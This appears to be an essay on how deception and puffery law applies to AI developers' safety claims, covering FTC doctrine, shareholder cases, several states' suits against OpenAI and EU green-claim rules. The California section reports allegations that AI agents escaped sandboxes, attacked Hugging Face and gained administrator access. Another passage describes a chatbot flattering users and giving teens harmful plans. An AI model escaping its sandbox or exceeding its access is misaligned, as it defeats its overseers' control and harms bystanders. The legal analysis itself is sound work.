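Suppose Larkfield advertises a chatbot as "tested by independent doctors", when two doctors on the company's payroll spent an afternoon with it. A reasonable parent would take "independent" to mean that Larkfield did not employ them, and the claim concerns health, so it is probably deceptive. It would not matter if Larkfield's marketing staff had thought the doctors were independent. Neither the test for deception nor the charge of safety washing requires bad faith.

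The FTC used the test on a technical claim in 2020, when it alleged that the video-call company Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption while keeping keys that could unlock customers' meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to regular outside security assessments but paid no fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can fine one that breaks the resulting order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for doing so.

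Safety frameworks fit the test less easily than advertisements because few people read one before choosing a chatbot, but that may not protect the developer. The FTC has long treated privacy policies, which also have few readers, as statements to consumers. A similar problem arose when Nike answered criticism of its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters to universities. In 2002, California's Supreme Court ruled four to three that these were commercial speech, so the state's consumer laws could apply to them. Nike settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

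### Puffery in two shareholder suits

A seller accused of deception can argue that its words were puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Under its policy statement, the FTC generally won't pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Judges apply a similar rule when shareholders sue a company for misleading them about its business, and two of those cases show how courts distinguish puffery from statements that can mislead.

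In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer after federal officials found serious failures in its Medicare plans and stopped it from enrolling new members. The shareholders cited statements in Cigna's code of ethics stressing integrity and obeying the law, and statements in its annual reports that it had established compliance policies and procedures. A federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the suit. It called the statements in the code a textbook example of puffery, and noted that those in the annual reports came with warnings about how complicated and changeable the rules were.

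The same court had reached the opposite result in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014). The 2010 share offering of JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, described the company's pollution-control equipment and the teams that monitored its waste 24 hours a day. Investors alleged that these measures were already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court reinstated their suit because the description could make a reasonable investor think the measures were working fairly well. It did not decide whether JinkoSolar had broken the law.

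An AI developer's statement that "we are committed to safe AI" resembles those in Cigna's code, while "a team monitors every internal test around the clock" resembles those in JinkoSolar's prospectus. The second statement is far more useful to readers, but a cautious lawyer would delete it because of the legal risk. The puffery doctrine therefore gives companies a reason to prefer the vague statements that critics of safety washing complain about.

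The same choice will matter more as developers sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was preparing its first public offering. Investors who buy under a misleading prospectus can sue the company without proving intent, and the federal protection for forecasts doesn't cover a first offering. The prospectus will therefore probably resemble Cigna's annual reports, with general assurances followed by long warnings.

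### When vague wording is riskier

The extra legal risk of a precise promise depends on how likely the company is to keep it. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a suit would cost Larkfield $100 million. Larkfield has a 5% chance of missing a precise promise and would lose 80% of the suits that followed. The promise's expected legal cost is therefore $4 million (0.05 × 0.8 × $100 million). A vague slogan has a 50% chance of looking bad after an accident, but courts would dismiss most of the suits and Larkfield would lose 5%. The slogan's expected legal cost is $2.5 million (0.5 × 0.05 × $100 million).

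If better procedures cut Larkfield's chance of missing the promise to 2%, the promise's expected cost falls to $1.6 million, less than the slogan's. So the law mostly discourages companies from making precise promises when they doubt they will keep them. However, some of those companies are honest and working on unsolved problems, and it is a real loss when they stay silent.

A slogan can also lose its protection as puffery because of its context. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the pizza chain Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", was puffery by itself but became a claim of fact when combined with advertisements comparing the chain's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what people bought. The word "safe" could similarly take on a definite meaning beside a list of parental controls.

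Judges may be less forgiving of a company's safety statements when safety is central to its business. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, a federal judge let shareholders sue the mine's owner, Massey Energy, over safety statements that ranged from general assurances to published accident rates.

A company could lose some claims even if it promised nothing, so vague wording does not protect it from them. The FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. States can sue for negligence or a defective design.

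### The statements Florida quotes

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Office of the Florida Attorney General, 2026) makes ten claims, including deception, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and names Sam Altman as a defendant. Its legal test for deception closely follows the FTC's. The table sorts the main statements by precision. Everything in the last column is an allegation.

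| Statement by OpenAI or Altman | How specific | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Vague | OpenAI put product launches first and dissolved safety teams |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Vague | ChatGPT makes serious errors about medicine, law and tax |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Partly specific | The free version has no age check, and parental controls work only if a family links its accounts |
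| The Preparedness Framework requires extensive testing of high-risk systems (Florida's paraphrase) | Fairly specific | OpenAI cut months of testing for GPT-4o to one week to launch a day before Google |
| A team working on AI that might turn against people would get 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Florida's paraphrase) | Specific | The work got 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest and worst chips |

Florida mentions the compute pledge in the last row, the most precise of these statements, only as background to its case. Its list of deceptive acts begins with OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT is safe, including the words about its mission. This is probably because materiality matters as well as precision. A parent choosing a chatbot cares whether it is safe for a child, and is unlikely to care how OpenAI allocates its compute.

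A claim based on the pledge would also be hard to prove. Florida dates the pledge to 2022, but OpenAI made it in 2023, and Florida omits that it covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured. The 1% to 2% figure comes from a New Yorker article, and a court would need OpenAI's own records to confirm it.

In the sentence about teenagers, "helps keep" is a weak claim, since a seat belt helps keep passengers safe even though some die wearing one. But "by default" implies that protection is working before anyone changes a setting. Against this, Florida cites the missing age check and researchers who posed as teenagers and received brief warnings followed by detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. OpenAI could reply that other protections for teenagers operate automatically. A court could test that reply by examining how the product worked on a given date, which it could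 not do with a statement about a company's mission.

Florida alleges OpenAI's public statements from "personal knowledge" and everything else on "information and belief". It therefore claims direct knowledge of what OpenAI told the public, but has yet to prove that the statements were misleading. Much of its evidence comes from newspapers, other people's lawsuits and academic studies, some of which examined other chatbots as well as ChatGPT. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Courthouse News asked about the suit.

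Penalties under Florida law could be much larger than those under SB 53. Florida allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of its residents under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such users, the maximum would be $200 million, or 200 times SB 53's limit for a single violation. The maximum would be far smaller if the court counted advertisements instead of users.

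### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general joined the comparable litigation against Meta in 2023.

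The suits differ in emphasis. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, especially for minors. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana allege misleading statements about safety, and the Arkansas Attorney General's office (2026) announced its case as a suit "for Misleading Arkansans". *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026), an opinion piece, says the disputed marketing presented ChatGPT as safe, reliable and appropriate for teenagers. The claim about teenagers is easier to test than the vague terms "safe" and "reliable", because it names a group whose needs experts can study.

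Iowa's approach avoids some of the difficulty with puffery. Its accusation about warnings concerns what OpenAI left out, so the company can't defeat it by showing that its slogans were vague. OpenAI would have to argue that its warnings were adequate or that the missing information was not material.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. "Industry-leading" is a good example of puffery. The rest of the reply is more useful because it lists features outsiders can check: parental controls, reminders to take breaks, and protections suited to a user's age. However, checking these features would not establish what OpenAI told parents before it introduced them.

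The cases were less than two months old in early December. Defendants ordinarily begin by asking the judge to dismiss the suit, and OpenAI could argue puffery at that stage. A refusal to dismiss would mean only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. Many such cases settle without a finding. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

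### California's suit over monitoring

California sued on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead cites the state's unfair competition law, which was at issue in the Nike case, and its public nuisance law.

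California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in "sandboxes", which are computing environments sealed off from other systems. It calls these statements misleading. According to the complaint:

- Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days.
- OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.
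- OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- Agents also gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

This case is much closer to JinkoSolar than to Cigna. Although "robust" is vague, "monitoring" has a clear meaning, and a company that was not monitoring a model at all could hardly defend the claim by arguing about what "robust" means. OpenAI's chief scientist had already acknowledged that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. A court would still need the exact wording and date of each assurance. If OpenAI had said only that it monitored the models it sold, the statement could be true even though the company left an experimental model unmonitored.

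California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by handing over mostly public material and redacted messages. Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. That may persuade a judge to order fewer changes, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading.

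Deception law protects people who might act on a statement. It does little for bystanders, such as people whose data is on a hacked server but who have never used ChatGPT or read anything by OpenAI. The nuisance claim matters for them because it concerns harm to the public and does not require anyone to have relied on OpenAI's assurances. Alabama was investigating the same attack. In August, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's office, announced a subpoena about the company's oversight and safeguards.

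### What the FTC is looking for

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency had opened the inquiry in the summer. Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the confirmation came a day after several industry leaders signed the White House accord.

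On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of what the public knows about them comes from one unnamed source who spoke to Axios. Citing this source, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make senior executives testify. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas concern potential consumer protection violations but declined to comment further.

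The FTC may have asked for both marketing material and incident records so that it could compare what the companies told customers with what happened. It could equally want both for an investigation of unfair practices, where the statements matter less. The agency has not disclosed which theory it is pursuing, which statements interest it, or whether it regards a safety framework as a statement to consumers. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and an investigation can end without a case.

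If the FTC treated safety frameworks as statements to consumers, it could challenge any developer's broken promise in a voluntary policy that SB 53 doesn't cover, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical threshold. Developers might respond by keeping their promises more carefully, or by rewriting them with qualifiers such as "may" and "where appropriate".

### How the law treats vague green claims

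Environmental marketing had this problem decades earlier, since "eco-friendly" is as hard to disprove as "responsible AI". The FTC's 2012 Green Guides take almost the opposite approach to the puffery doctrine. The FTC reasons that consumers may take a general environmental claim to mean that a product has wide benefits and perhaps no harmful effects. Hardly any seller could prove that, so the FTC tells marketers not to make such claims without qualification. A seller can write "eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" if the recycled materials make the product better for the environment and nothing else in the advertisement suggests wider benefits.

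Pictures can also make an advertisement misleading. One example in the Guides is an advertisement that shows a laser printer in a bird's nest in a dense forest, with the words "Buy our printer. Make a change." The words include no environmental claim, but the FTC considers the advertisement as a whole likely to mislead. But the Guides are not binding, and the FTC must still prove deception in each case.

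The European Union has gone further with its directive on empowering consumers for the green transition, whose rules have applied since 27 September 2026. The directive bans generic environmental claims unless the seller can demonstrate recognised excellent performance, for example through the EU's official ecolabel. It also bans advertising a feature as special if the law requires it of every similar product, which is close to the cost test. Its rules for claims about the future correspond to several of the other tests.

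| What a claim about future environmental performance needs | Closest of the eight tests |
|---|---|
| Clear, objective and verifiable commitments that the public can read | Required act; public evidence |
| Measurable targets with deadlines | Condition |
| A detailed and realistic plan, including the resources to carry it out | Required act; cost, in part |
| Regular checks by an independent expert, with findings available to consumers | Outside judge; public evidence |

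A company that wrote "we will be carbon neutral by 2040" without a plan to do so would break these rules as soon as it published the claim, so regulators could act before 2040.

The directive covers the environment, not AI safety, but an older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, does cover some safety pledges. It forbids a company from falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. A company that told European customers it had signed the Dumfries House Principles, which have no signatories, could therefore violate this rule. The law can also treat breaking a code as misleading if the company advertised that it was bound by the code and the broken commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". That condition is fair to companies, but, as with puffery, it means that a code full of aspirations creates no liability.

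### What a rule for "safe AI" would need

A rule modelled on those for green claims would first list words, such as "safe", "responsible" and "trustworthy", that developers could use in marketing only if they explained them in the same place. Developers would have to state the model, the danger, the test and the result. For example, "Larkfield's assistant is safe for teenagers" might become "Version 4 gave harmful advice in 3 of 1,000 test conversations with researchers posing as teenagers, in a study by an outside clinic in March." Parents could compare that figure with a rival's, and regulators could check it.

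A safety claim based on a test would also need an expiry date. A washing powder may keep the same recipe for years, but a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight, so a test of version 4 is weak evidence about version 5. The EU's requirements for claims about the future could apply with few changes. Under them, OpenAI's 20% pledge would have needed a published baseline and an independent check.

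The ecolabel is the hardest part of the rules on environmental claims to copy for AI. Officials can measure the energy or water that a product uses, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe. Several popular safety tests mostly track general ability, so a certificate based on them would favor large models for being more capable. Until better measures exist, a rule should probably require developers to report specific results and forbid them from summarizing those results as "safe".

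In the United States, the FTC could publish guides of this kind without a new statute, as it did for green claims. They would help most with products that people choose for themselves. Unless a developer also had a duty to publish test results, it could comply by deleting the word "safe" from its advertisements and saying nothing about safety. The guides would also do little about the danger from a model that a company trains in private and never advertises.
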